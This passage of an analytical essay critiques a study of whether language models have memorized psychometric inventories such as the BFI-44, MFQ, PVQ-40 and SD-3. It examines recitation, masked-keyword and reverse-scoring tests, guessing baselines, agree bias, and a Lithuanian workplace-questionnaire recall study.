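Zhu and colleagues also found that shuffling the sentences during training raised accuracy to 97% or more, even without recitation. This suggests that the difficulty came from seeing the text in a single order. Copies of the BFI-44 usually keep the same order too, so a model could well learn the sequence without learning to start from the middle.

The prompt in the recitation test made it harder to find an item by its number, because it told the models to output only the requested item. To go through the list in order, a model would have to do so in a reasoning trace, which the grader does not see, before answering. Two papers found that such reasoning helps models recall facts even when the answer does not have to be worked out. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) attributes part of the gain to related facts that the model writes down, which make the right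 one easier to recall. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) estimates that leading models can recall 10–20% of the facts it tested only by reasoning first.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* lists GPT-5 among the models that reason by default and GPT-4.1 among those that don't. Part of the gap between their ratings on the BFI-44, 5.74 against 1.92, may therefore reflect how well they retrieve the items, rather than how well they know them. GPT-4.1 might recite much of the inventory if asked for all of it in order. But reasoning can't explain the whole gap, because it helps a model recall an item only if the model has learned it. GPT-5-nano, from the same family as GPT-5, refused 62% of the requests and averaged 1.90 on the rest. Gemini 2.5 Flash, from another family listed as reasoning by default, averaged 1.89.

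The item numbers used in the test may also differ from those in the version a model memorized. Jones and Paulhus, who developed the SD-3, settled on 27 items, while Han and colleagues give its length as 24. If the three missing items were not the last three, a model that had memorized the original perfectly would recite correct items at the wrong numbers. The MFQ's two attention checks are items 6 and 22, so in a copy without them every item after the fifth has a lower number. This could partly explain why the models did far worse on the MFQ than on the trait definitions. The BFI-44 is less prone to this problem, and GPT-5 scored higher on it than on the other inventories.

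A low score on the published test is weak evidence that a model has not memorized the items, because the model may know their wording but not their order. Researchers could test the two separately by asking for the complete inventory, counting each genuine item wherever it appears, and then checking the sequence.

### How strong is "strong contamination"?

The paper's abstract concludes that popular inventories such as the BFI-44 and PVQ-40 "exhibit strong contamination", and that models memorize their items. The recitation test gives evidence of this for four of the 21 models, and for one inventory, the BFI-44. It fully supports the conclusion for GPT-5, gives good evidence that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has memorized part of the inventory, and gives suggestive evidence for GLM-4.5 and GPT-5-mini.

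The test gives hardly any evidence that models can recite PVQ-40 items. GPT-5 has the highest rating, 2.77, and no other model exceeds 2.0. Ten models score above the definition's similarity of 0.41, but their ratings are so low that they probably wrote about the right value without reproducing the item. Han and colleagues advise that a score close to the definition's suggests knowledge at the level of a generic description. By that rule, their overall average of 0.31 is not evidence that models in general can recall items.

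The claim about the PVQ-40 therefore depends on the other tasks, where the models did better at filling in masked words and applying the scoring rules. Those tasks show the model most or all of the item, so it can rely more on understanding the text and less on memory.

GPT-5's success establishes that it saw the BFI-44 in training, but the other models' failures leave open whether they saw the inventories too. "Strong" is a fair description of what GPT-5 could do with the BFI-44, but the recitation results don't support it as a description of all 21 models.

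Later researchers have been more careful. *FATE-5* (2026), which presents a method for controlling the personality that a model expresses, cites the study only to say that questionnaire items "may also appear" in training data. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested 37 newer models on Lithuanian workplace items and found very little recall.

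## Filling in a masked keyword

The second memory test in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* gives the model an item with one word missing, which the model has to fill in. Because the test does not depend on the item's place in the list, it is more likely to detect learning in a model that learned the items out of order, but it also makes guessing easier.

### One missing word

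A psychology expert chose the most informative keyword in each item. The paper's example is "I see myself as someone who is reserved", from a ten-item version of the Big Five Inventory, where the missing word is "reserved". Han and colleagues measured how far four annotators agreed, using Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

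A kappa of 0 means the annotators agreed no more often than expected by chance, and 1 means they always agreed. The four inventories had kappas between 0.75 and 0.92, so the annotations were fairly consistent. But people can agree on a sentence's most important word whether or not it is easy to guess.

The prompt described the sentence as a psychometric inventory item and asked the model to guess the keyword. It did not name the inventory, so a model that had memorized the item had to recognize it from the rest of the sentence. Asking for a guess also gave models less reason to decline than the recitation prompt did.

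The score is the share of items for which the model gave exactly the right word:

success rate = (1 ÷ N) × Σ I(kₙ = k̂ₙ)

N is the number of items, kₙ is the published keyword of item n, and k̂ₙ is the model's reply. I is 1 if the two match and 0 otherwise. A synonym scores 0, such as "quiet" when the published word is "reserved".

Even a model that had memorized the BFI-44 perfectly would have an expected score below 100%, because some items become identical when their keywords are masked. "Is talkative", "Is reserved" and "Is inventive" all become "Is …". Three other items become "Tends to be …" and two become "Can be …". The model would average at most one correct answer per group, so its highest possible expected score is 39 of the 44 items, or 89%.

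### Completing what a model would not recite

The 21 models averaged 39% across the four inventories. The table shows five of the models, and its last row gives the 10th percentile, which is the third-lowest of the 21 scores.

| Model | BFI-44 | MFQ (moral foundations) | PVQ-40 (values) | SD-3 (dark traits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84% | 81% | 88% | 61% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73% | 52% | 82% | 51% |
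| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 67% | 46% | 80% | 61% |
| GPT-5-mini | 57% | 44% | 63% | 51% |
| GLM-4.5 | 32% | 27% | 41% | 21% |
| Average of all 21 | 34% | 35% | 57% | 31% |
| 10th percentile | 16% | 25% | 41% | 18% |

GPT-5 filled in 84% of the masked keywords on the BFI-44 correctly, or about 37 items, two short of the ceiling. This is consistent with its near-perfect recitation of the same inventory.

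On the MFQ, GPT-5 supplied about 26 of the 32 keywords (81%) but recited the items poorly by number. It would show this pattern if it had learned the items under different numbers or in no particular order. Easy items can't fully explain the 81%, because the other models had the same items and none exceeded 52%. GPT-5 may be better at guessing than the other models, but it would have to be far better.

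Two Claude models refused to recite most items but could often fill in the missing keywords. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to recite nearly all the SD-3 items, yet it completed 61% of them, level with GPT-5 and about twice the average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused almost every request to recite BFI-44 items, yet it had the second-highest completion rate, at 73%. A researcher who had only the recitation results might have concluded that neither model knew these inventories.

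GLM-4.5's recitations of the BFI-44 were rated slightly above GPT-5-mini's, but GLM-4.5 completed only 32% of the items, compared with 57% for GPT-5-mini. This may be because only the recitation prompt names the inventory. A model might need the name to retrieve a list that it can't retrieve from a fragment such as "Is …".

### How much the sentence gives away

These comparisons assume that a model usually produces the correct word from memory, but for many items it could infer the word from context. PVQ-40 items are short portraits in which the second sentence often explains the first. One says that it is important to a man to be rich, and that he "wants to have a lot of money and expensive things". If "rich" is masked, the only other likely word is "wealthy".

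The Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) includes the item "Chastity is an important and valuable virtue". With the first word masked, the sentence could be about honesty, patience, courage or loyalty, and few people would guess "chastity". A success rate counts "chastity" and "rich" equally, even though "chastity" is harder to guess from context.

Ravichander, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models*, turn this difference in predictability into a method. They mask words with high surprisal, a measure of how unexpected a word is in its context:

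surprisal = −log P(word | context)

With logarithms to base 2, a word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1, and a word with a probability of one in a thousand has a surprisal of about 10. They also try a simpler measure, the number of words more likely to appear in the same place. For "rich" that number might be zero or one, while for "chastity" it could be dozens. The probabilities come from BERT, a model small enough to have memorized relatively little.

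An experiment by Ravichander and colleagues shows why informative words are a poor choice for a memory test. It used GPQA, a set of expert-written science questions released after GPT-3.5's training data ended, so the model had almost certainly never seen them. GPT-3.5 still correctly guessed 39% of the informative words, which were chosen by ChatGPT, as in an earlier method. It guessed 17% when the researchers masked improbable words instead, and 7% after they removed words that another fairly small model could guess. Once they had trained GPT-3.5 on the questions, it guessed 89% of the informative words, 90% of the improbable ones and 85% of those that remained after the filter.

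A model that has thoroughly memorized a text will therefore score high on both kinds of word. But a model that has never seen the text can also score high on informative words, and Han and colleagues' expert chose words for being informative. Their 21 models also averaged 39%, but the match is a coincidence, since exam questions provide far more context than "Is …" does. Still, models can reach an average of that size without any memory of the test.

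Researchers who study novels avoid the problem by masking something that the context can't supply. In *Speak, Memory*, Chang, Soni and colleagues (2023) removed a character's name from passages that contained no other names. One of the researchers tried the task without looking anything up and got none right. Always answering "Mary" would have been right 0.6% of the time. GPT-4 supplied 98% of the missing names in *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, which guessing can hardly explain. Inventory items have no equivalent of a character's name. Their keywords are mostly ordinary words for traits and values, and the rest of the sentence is there to make their meaning clear.

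Guessing is the obvious explanation for the high scores on the PVQ-40, where the average is 57% and even the 10th-percentile model reaches 41%. But longer items could also help a model remember. Srivastava, Korukluoglu and colleagues (2025), in *OWL*, repeated the missing-name test with 20 well-known novels and found that accuracy on the English text rose from about 9% for the shortest passages to 33% for the longest. Since names are so hard to guess, most of that increase probably came from better recall. The second sentence of a PVQ-40 item might help with both guessing and recall, and the success rate doesn't distinguish between them.

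### A baseline drawn from the same models

Han and colleagues use the 10th-percentile score as a baseline, so that readers can compare a model with a low scorer on the same inventory. They rightly attach a caveat to this baseline, because a low score among these 21 models is different from the score of a model that has never seen the inventory.

If even the weakest models had memorized some of the items, the baseline would include that memory, and subtracting it would make the other models look less contaminated than they are. The baseline could also be too low, because the low scorers include small models, which tend to be worse at guessing as well as at remembering. Even without having seen the items, GPT-5 might guess far more words than they do, and subtracting the baseline would then overstate how much it remembers.

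The PVQ-40 results show how arbitrary the baseline can be. The lowest score is 30%, from Qwen3-235B, a large model that scored 50% in the first version of the paper. A drop that large suggests a cause other than exposure, perhaps replies in the wrong format. GLM-4.5 and GPT-4.1-nano have the next lowest scores, both about 41%. (The paper prints 1% for GPT-4.1-nano, but the average of 57% implies about 41%.) GLM-4.5's recitations had suggested some memory of the BFI-44, so it is an odd stand-in for a model with no exposure to psychological questionnaires.

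A little arithmetic shows how much depends on the baseline. Suppose a model remembers a share m of the keywords and guesses the others correctly at a rate g. Its success rate s is then m + (1 − m) × g, which gives

m = (s − g) ÷ (1 − g)

This is the same correction for chance as in kappa. It assumes that the remembered items would have been as easy to guess as the rest. If the 10th-percentile score of 41% is the true guessing rate for the PVQ-40, the average model remembers (0.57 − 0.41) ÷ 0.59, or about 27% of the keywords. The same calculation for the BFI-44, with a guessing rate of 16%, gives 21%. The correction shrinks the PVQ-40's lead from 23 percentage points to about 6.

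If an unexposed model could guess 57% of the PVQ-40 keywords, the average model could get its score without remembering any of them. GPT-5 would still have to remember about 72% of them, so the evidence that it has memorized much of the PVQ-40 holds even with a very generous allowance for guessing. The evidence about the typical model depends almost entirely on how many keywords an unexposed model can guess, which nobody has measured.

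### Measuring the guesses

The most direct way to measure guessing is to give the model the same task with text it can't have seen. Srivastava and colleagues did this with books published in 2024. GPT-4o supplied 38.6% of the missing names in the well-known English novels, while the models together supplied 1.5% in the new books. Almost all of GPT-4o's success on the famous novels must therefore have come from training on them or on text about them.

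*Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) applies the same idea to multiple-choice exams. Models had to reconstruct a hidden wrong answer option, whose exact wording can't be inferred from the question. Three models succeeded substantially less often on newly generated questions than on those from existing benchmarks.

For a personality inventory, a psychologist could write new items about the same traits, with the same length and sentence patterns, and the same expert could choose the words to mask. Each model would complete both the published and the new items. Its success rate on the new items would be its guessing rate, so researchers would not have to use GPT-4.1-nano's results to estimate how well GPT-5 can guess. If GPT-5 completed 88% of the published PVQ-40 items and 45% of the new ones, the difference would be strong evidence of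 memory. If it completed 80% of the new ones, most of its lead over the other models could come from better guessing.

The new keywords would have to be about as predictable as the published ones, or the comparison would measure the difference in difficulty instead of memorization. A small model's surprisal scores could help match the two sets, though small models also memorize text. BERT correctly supplied 13% of the missing names in *Fifty Shades of Grey*, and Chang and colleagues found the novel in a copy of one of BERT's training collections. The writers would also have to keep the new items off the web, since a later model could learn them.

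People who have never seen the inventory could provide a second check by filling in the same blanks. *Memory in humans and deep language models* (2022) draws on an experiment in which 50 people filled in missing words from a story after hearing it, and another 50 did so without hearing it. The second group's answers show how much the context alone reveals. The paper also gives partial credit for words close in meaning to the missing one. That scoring would be a mistake for inventory items, because only the exact word could show that a reader remembers the item. Answering "wealthy" when the missing word is "rich" shows only that the reader understood the sentence.

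## Matching items to traits and scoring reverse-keyed items

The three remaining tests in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* are item–trait matching, option scoring and target-score matching, all of which show the model the whole item. The 21 models did far better on these tests than at reciting items or filling in keywords. Han and colleagues conclude that the best models have internalized the scoring rules, including those for reverse-keyed items. But each prompt supplies much of what a scoring key would, so a careful reader who had never seen the inventories could also do well.

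### The three tasks

In item–trait matching, the model receives the inventory's name, a list of its traits and one item, and has to choose a single trait from the list. The score is F1, which combines precision (the share of the items the model assigned to a trait that belong to it) and recall (the share of the trait's items that the model assigned to it).

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

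Suppose a model assigns ten BFI-44 items to agreeableness, including eight of the nine that belong there. Its precision is 8 ÷ 10, its recall is 8 ÷ 9, and its F1 for agreeableness is 0.84. The final score is the average F1 over all the traits. Random guessing among five traits would score about 0.2, and the models averaged 0.94 over the four inventories.

The option-scoring prompt shows an item, the trait it measures and the possible answers, and asks for the points that each answer earns. "Tends to find fault with others" counts against agreeableness, so the correct reply, from the strongest disagreement to the strongest agreement, is 5, 4, 3, 2, 1. The error is the average distance between the correct points, s, and the model's, ŝ, over N items with R answers each:

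error = (1 ÷ (N × R)) × Σ |s − ŝ|

On a 5-point scale, random numbers would be off by 1.60 points on average. The models' average error was 0.44.

Target-score matching reverses the task. The prompt gives the item, the trait, the answer options and a target score, and the model has to choose the answer that earns that score. To score 5 on the reverse-keyed item "Tends to find fault with others", it should choose the strongest disagreement. Han and colleagues asked for the lowest, middle and highest score on each item and measured how far the score of the model's choice was from the target. On a 5-point scale, a random choice misses by an average of 2 points when the target is 1 or 5 and 1.2 when it is 3, for an overall average of 1.73. The models' average error was 0.45.

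The two prompts about points name the trait and remind the model to reverse the scoring where necessary. They don't name the inventory, so a model that relied on a memorized scoring key would first have to recognize which inventory the item came from.

### Naming the trait

Almost every model could identify the trait an item measures. In the study's first version, GPT-5 matched all the BFI-44 items correctly, for an F1 of 1.00, and GPT-4.1-nano scored 0.93. But GPT-5 could recite nearly the whole inventory, while GPT-4.1-nano showed no sign of recalling it, so a high matching score is weak evidence that a model remembers the items.

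Understanding the items is a simpler explanation than remembering the key without them, though the models might have done that. The sentence encoder that Song and colleagues used matched most items to the right trait by meaning alone.

Their rewritten BFI-44 items, which hide the trait, provide another check. If language models had relied on memory of the published wording, the rewriting should have hurt them more than it hurt the encoder, which only compares meanings. But the encoder's accuracy fell from 77% to 48%, a steeper drop than the language models'. The two measures differ, so the drops aren't strictly comparable, but they give no sign that the language models lost an advantage from memory.

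Milano, Ponticorvo and Marocco (2025), in *Comparing Human Expertise and Large Language Models Embeddings in Content Validity Assessment*, compared how well embeddings and graduate psychology students matched items to traits. The students did better on the Big Five Questionnaire, whose items describe behaviour in more detail, and the embeddings did better on the concise items of the Big Five Inventory. This makes sense if the embeddings depend on words that nearly name the trait, such as "talkative". The Big Five Inventory is probably also more common online, so the comparison doesn't rule out that memorized items helped the embeddings.

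### A model that never reverses

Random answering is too easy a baseline for option scoring, because a model can do much better without reading the item at all. It only has to reply 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 every time. This is correct for every positively keyed item. For a reverse-keyed item, the five numbers are off by 4, 2, 0, 2 and 4 points, an average of 2.4. The BFI-44 has 16 reverse-keyed items, so a model that never reverses has an error of

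(16 × 2.4) ÷ 44 = 0.87

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, scored 0.87 on the BFI-44 in both versions of the study, and its score did not vary across the revision's three runs. The other inventories show the same pattern.

| Inventory | Expected error if a model never reverses | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| BFI-44 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| SD-3 | 0.40, if 4 of the 24 items are reverse-keyed | 0.40 |
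| PVQ-40 | 0 | 0.00 |
| MFQ | 0 | 0.00 |

The expected error is zero for the PVQ-40 and the MFQ because neither has reverse-keyed items. Every PVQ-40 portrait describes someone who holds the value in question, and a higher rating on any scored MFQ item means more concern with the part of morality it measures. The prediction of 0.40 for the SD-3 is less certain because it assumes that the 24-item version omits one of the five reverse-keyed items in Jones and Paulhus's 27-item original.

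The published figures are averages, so they don't directly show that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite never reversed a score. That inference is fairly safe, though, because any other set of mistakes would have to produce the same four averages.

The BFI-44 result alone would be weaker evidence, because Qwen3-235B had an almost identical error of 0.86 on that inventory in the revision even though it did reverse items. It matched every target score on the BFI-44, which requires reversing. Its errors on the PVQ-40 and MFQ were 1.11 and 1.41, where a model that never reversed would have had none. These errors probably came from some replies being in the wrong format.

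Always replying 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 (or 1 to 6 on the longer scales), regardless of the items, would give an average error of 0.32 over the four inventories. The 21 models did worse on average, with an error of 0.44, though a few very poor results account for much of this. Llama 3.1 405B was off by more than 2 points on every inventory, which is worse than random. It did much better at choosing answers to match target scores, so it too may have had trouble with the format.

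On the MFQ, reversing an item could only increase a model's error. Reversing an item on a 6-point scale changes its score by 3 points on average, so each wrongly reversed item among the 30 adds 0.10 to the error. GPT-4.1's error was 0.10 in all three runs and GPT-5-mini's was 0.20, which match the errors expected from reversing one and two items, respectively.

The wording of the MFQ could easily cause this mistake. Half of it asks how relevant various considerations are to judging right and wrong, such as whether someone showed a lack of respect for authority. People who rate this as extremely relevant score high on authority, but a model might read "lack of respect" as the opposite of the trait and reverse the points. In the revision, only Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which apparently never reversed any items, got a perfect score on the MFQ.

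Low errors on the MFQ and PVQ-40 are therefore not evidence that a model can identify which items to reverse. The BFI-44, which reverses 16 of its 44 items, is a better test. Both Claude models, GLM-4.5 and Qwen3-32B made no errors on it in the revision, so they must have reversed exactly those 16. They could have done this from memory or inferred the direction from each item's wording and the trait's name.

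### Hitting a target score

Han and colleagues expected a model that had memorized an inventory's wording and scoring to be able to produce a requested score. But a model might also produce the score without having memorized either. The revised results for the BFI-44 show little connection between success at this task and memory of the items.

| Model | Masked keywords completed | Error in option scoring | Error in target-score matching |
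|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73% | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 67% | 0.00 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 52% | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| GLM-4.5 | 32% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 21% | 0.87 | 1.04 |
| Qwen3-32B | 18% | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| GLM-4-32B | 12% | 0.15 | 0.81 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed four times as many keywords as Qwen3-32B, but its error in matching target scores was seven times as large. The smaller Qwen3-14B missed the targets by only 0.03, although its attempts to recite the BFI-44 averaged 1.59 on the 6-point similarity scale.

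Reasoning before answering explains these results better than memory does. In the first version of the study, the three GPT-5 models, the three Qwen3 models and the two GLM-4.5 models came within 0.04 of the BFI-44 targets. All eight belong to families that normally write a reasoning trace before answering. The other 13 models missed by at least 0.21, though they include Gemini 2.5 Flash, which can also reason.

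A model that answers immediately has to judge the item's direction, reverse the score and find the matching answer in a single step. The two Claude models often chose the wrong answer for a target even though they could correctly state the points for every answer, so their errors seem to come from misapplying the scoring key rather than not knowing it.

The middle target can't show whether a model reverses items, because an answer of 3 scores 3 with or without reversal. A model that never reversed would miss by 4, 0 and 4 points on each reverse-keyed item at the low, middle and high targets, which gives an error of 0.97 over the whole BFI-44. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's error was close to that, at 1.04. But the model also missed by 0.57 on the PVQ-40, where failing to reverse adds no error, so it must have made other mistakes too.

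GPT-5 hit the targets almost perfectly on the other three inventories but missed by 0.39 on the MFQ, and no model missed by less than 0.31. The numbering of the scale may be the cause. The published MFQ numbers its answers from 0 to 5. The option-scoring prompt states that all scores are positive integers, which suggests that the study numbered them from 1 to 6, but the target-score prompt doesn't include this note. A model that used the published numbers would then choose an answer one point too high for the lowest and middle targets. If so, the models did worse on the MFQ because they recalled its published scale.

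### Working out the direction

An item's topic doesn't show whether it is reverse-keyed. *semanticfa* (2026), which presents software for analysing questionnaires from their wording alone, describes how Hommel and Arslan used embeddings to predict how scales relate to one another. They had to multiply the embeddings of reverse-keyed items by −1, so they needed to know in advance which items were reverse-keyed. *Discovering Semantic Structures in Psychological Scales* (2026) instead rewrites such items before comparing them, so that "I am quiet around strangers" becomes "I am talkative around strangers".

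Current language models can judge which direction an item is scored in without a published key. *Multidimensional Political Attitudes and Polarization Across 141 Countries* (Ibrahim, Omari and Kaufman, 2026) combined 1,299 political survey questions, which required knowing the direction of each one. For example, "Immigrants take jobs away" and "immigrants are good for the economy" measure the same attitude in opposite directions. A fixed rule for reading the answer labels gave the right direction for only 6 of 23 questions.

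The researchers used Claude Opus 5 to code some of the remaining questions, giving it each question's text, its answers and the meaning of the scale. In a trial on 56 questions that they had already coded by hand, the model agreed with them on 52, including 48 of the 50 about which it was highly confident. The researchers had built the combined scales, so the model could not have recalled a standard scoring key. Option scoring supplies nearly the same information, and personality items are usually simpler than political questions. Claude Opus 5 is newer than any model in Han and colleagues' study, but the result shows that high accuracy at this task doesn't require memory of a key.

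Researchers also get the scoring direction wrong, and the mistake is hard to notice because, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out, a question scored backwards still produces plausible numbers. Correcting the direction of 277 questions changed their estimates more than any of their statistical choices did. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), which examines models as substitutes for survey respondents, describes an earlier audit that compared models' raw answers with people's reversed answers on every reverse-keyed item. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite seems to have made the same error.

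### Reciting the key without the items

A test of memory for the scoring key would have to withhold the items' wording. The tester could name an inventory and ask for the trait and direction of a numbered item, or for the numbers of all the reverse-keyed items. The BFI-44 has 16 reverse-keyed items, and there are about 417 billion ways to choose 16 items from 44, so a model could hardly guess the list. No published study appears to have tried this with language models.

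Models have had many chances to learn such lists, and research papers continue to publish them. *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines* (2026) lists by number the 50 reverse-keyed items in the HEXACO-100, a longer version of the inventory that Miotto and colleagues gave to GPT-3. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) prints BFI-44 items with their traits and marks the reverse-keyed ones "(R)".

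The tester should ask for each item's scoring direction as well as its trait, because the BFI-44's traits follow a regular rotation that a model could apply without remembering each item. A perfect list from GPT-5 would show that it remembered the inventory, but not that it had memorized the key separately. GPT-5 can recite most of the inventory by number, so it could recall that item 2 is "Tends to find fault with others" and work out that it counts against agreeableness. A correct list from a model that couldn't recite the items would be much better evidence that it had memorized the key.

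### Agreeing with an item and its opposite

A model can score items correctly and still answer them inconsistently. Early chatbots often agreed with both an item and its opposite, such as "I am extraverted" and "I am introverted".

Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, measured this tendency in GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 with the 50-item IPIP questionnaire. They reverse-scored the reverse-keyed items and subtracted the average for those items from the average for the positively keyed ones. The result, which they called agree bias, should be near 0 for a consistent respondent and would be 5 − 1 = 4 for someone who answered 5 to everything. GPT-4 scored 0.6, higher than 89% of a sample of about a million people, and the other two models scored 1.5.

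Those models are long out of date, but the inconsistency has survived in newer ones. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave a 300-item IPIP inventory to 56 models, including versions of GPT-5.4 and Claude. They separated each model's answers for a trait into two parts:

trait = 3 + (F − R) ÷ 2

bias = (F + R) ÷ 2 − 3

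F is the average raw answer to the positively keyed items, R is the average raw answer to the reverse-keyed items, and 3 is the midpoint of the scale. If F is 4 and R is 3, the model's trait score is 3.5 and its bias is 0.5. Bias defined this way is half the agree bias in the earlier study, so GPT-4's agree bias of 0.6 would be 0.3 here.

Among 20,993 people, those who agreed more with forward-keyed items agreed less with reverse-keyed ones. The correlation between F and R ranged from −0.69 to −0.82, depending on the trait. Across the models, it ranged from +0.61 to +0.81. Models that gave high ratings to "I worry about things" also tended to give high ratings to statements like "I keep my cool". The correlations stayed positive without the five models that gave the same answer to every item. They also barely changed when Meyer and colleagues left out the reverse-keyed items that contained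 negations, so trouble with words like "don't" can't explain them.

Meyer and colleagues attribute 81–90% of the variation between models to bias, compared with 9–16% of the variation between people. The figure for models doesn't measure how much bias affects any one model's answers. If most models describe themselves in similar ways, even a modest bias will account for most of the differences between them.

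The bias also varies by model, with some leaning toward agreement and others toward disagreement. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found a similar split on yes-or-no logic questions. It also cites a 2025 experiment by Braun with 37,975 variations of survey-style questions, in which models leaned toward "No" in English. The term "agree bias" described the 2023 models fairly well, but it doesn't fit the newer ones as a group.

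More capable models are less biased. The ten proprietary models in Meyer and colleagues' study had about as much bias as the median person on agreeableness and conscientiousness, but roughly twice as much on openness and extraversion.

Across all 56 models, bias was smaller on the personality inventory than on measures of risk-taking. Meyer and colleagues suggest this may be because training data contains more about personality tests and how people answer them. If so, exposure to this material affected the models' answers, an effect that is hard to find evidence for. But the difference may come from the format, because some of the risk measures ask models to choose between gambles instead of rating statements.

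A model that used the scoring key to present a particular personality would agree with items keyed in one direction and disagree with those keyed in the other. The positive correlations suggest that most of these models don't do this consistently when a prompt only asks them to rate a statement. In Han and colleagues' tests, by contrast, the prompt named the trait and told the model to reverse where necessary.

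The two studies used largely different models, and most of the 56 were open models with no more than 70 billion parameters, so the contrast is only suggestive. A researcher could test it directly by having the same models score the BFI-44 items in one session and answer them in another. If a model reversed all 16 items correctly when scoring but still agreed with both "Is talkative" and "Is reserved", it would be able to identify reverse-keyed items but not use that ability to answer consistently.

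## Verbatim recall of workplace questionnaires in 37 newer models

In August 2026, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė published a recall test on 37 newer models, in Lithuanian instead of English. To find out whether language models can replace people as survey respondents, they had models answer as particular Lithuanian employees and compared the results with the answers of 263 real employees. A model that had memorized the questionnaires might do well for that reason alone, so they also tested recall. The 37 models include GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and Han and colleagues had tested none of them.

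### Four questionnaires and two prompts

The 68 items come from four questionnaires, none of them a personality inventory. The Individual Work Performance Questionnaire (IWPQ) and the Attitudes Toward Change scale have 18 items each, and the Utrecht Work Engagement Scale (UWES-17) has 17. The other 15 items come from a scale about engagement with changes at work that Šarkauskaitė wrote for a 2020 master's thesis.

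The researchers used two kinds of prompt. In the first, they gave the model a questionnaire's name and an item number and asked for the item's wording, much as Han and colleagues had done. In the second, they showed the model one item in full and asked for the next, so it didn't have to find an item by its number.

The paper paraphrases the prompts instead of quoting them. Models that declined did so in Lithuanian, so the prompts were probably in Lithuanian too. Some replied only "NEŽINAU" ("I don't know"), in capitals, which suggests the prompt offered it as an answer.

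Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė scored the replies by edit distance from the published Lithuanian wording, adjusted for length, and counted anything up to 0.30 as high recall. Under this threshold, a reply could count as high recall even if it meant the opposite of the original item. For example, one of the attitude items, "Aš nemėgstu pokyčių" ("I don't like changes"), has 19 characters, and "Aš mėgstu pokyčius" ("I like changes") is four edits away. If the adjustment divides by the length of the longer text, as is usual, the distance is 4 ÷ 19 = 0.21, which is within the threshold. "Man nepatinka pokyčiai", another way of saying that one doesn't like changes, would score about 0.55 and fail. A test of verbatim recall should exclude paraphrases, but this threshold also allows some lucky matches on short items, especially when the model has just seen a similar one.

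### Three items at most

Even with this allowance, the models recalled almost nothing. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B had the highest rate of high recall, at 4.69%. Five other models reached 3.12%, and 22 of the 37 had no matches.

These percentages represent very few matches. The paper doesn't give the total number of items, but 3 matches out of 64 is 4.69% and 2 out of 64 is 3.12%. The four questionnaires have 64 items that follow another item, so the rates may come from the second kind of prompt alone, although the paper's cost breakdown counts 65 items. If 64 is right, one model matched three items, five matched two, nine matched one and the rest matched none, for a total of 22 matches in nearly 2,400 attempts. GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash are not among the top six, so each would have matched at most one item.

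The models failed in different ways. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models and Anthropic's Claude models mostly answered that they didn't know. Several Gemini and open-weight models invented plausible Lithuanian items, typically at a distance of 0.7 to 0.9 from the real ones. Zhipu's GLM-5.1 produced a long English reasoning trace that gave the IWPQ's correct length and began to list items such as "I worked efficiently". Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė judged this text consistent with the English version, but it earned no credit because only the Lithuanian wording counted.

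A model that declines to answer may still know something about the material. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, a 2026 study of simulated opinion polls, tested three models for contamination. Given the option of answering "unknown", they declined all 180 requests for the published results of named surveys. When the researchers asked instead where an estimate came from, 30 of 90 replies named the correct source. All 30 concerned three of the six sets of questions. The other three sets came from the Cooperative Election Study. No reply about them was correct, and 20 of 45 named the better-known Pew Research Center, so some of the correct answers may also have been guesses at a famous name.

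The Lithuanian test also lacks a positive control, a questionnaire that at least some of the models are known to be able to recite. If GPT-5.5 had recited the BFI-44 in response to the same prompts, its failure to recite the workplace items would be good evidence that it hadn't memorized them. If it had also declined to recite the BFI-44, the prompts would be the more likely cause of that failure.

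### Translated, and seldom reprinted

The Lithuanian results are consistent with GPT-5's ability to recite most of the BFI-44. Most of the 21 models in the earlier study recalled little even of that inventory, and the workplace items are much harder to have memorized. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė had a Lithuanian version of the Attitudes Toward Change scale only because Šarkauskaitė's thesis had needed a translation. That scale and the one written for the thesis contain 33 of the 68 items, so the Lithuanian wording of those 33 comes from a single document. The wording of the 18 IWPQ items probably does too. The UWES-17 has several Lithuanian translations, so a model could recite a genuine one and still fail.

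An experiment with novels suggests that a model can recognize a memorized text in a language in which it has never seen that text, but loses most of the detail. Srivastava and colleagues machine-translated 20 English books into six languages, including Yoruba and Tahitian, in which they could find no published translations of the books. GPT-4o named the book and author for 69% of the translated passages, but supplied only 6% of the missing character names, compared with 39% in the original English. Averaged across the models tested, recognition was lower for published translations than for the English originals, and lower still for the machine translations. The models identified 64% of English passages and 47% of the same passages in published Spanish, Turkish and Vietnamese translations.

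A Lithuanian item is harder to reproduce than a character's name, which usually changes little in translation. To match the thesis, a model that knew only the English item would have to translate it into nearly the same Lithuanian words. GLM-5.1's English trace is what one would expect from such a model.

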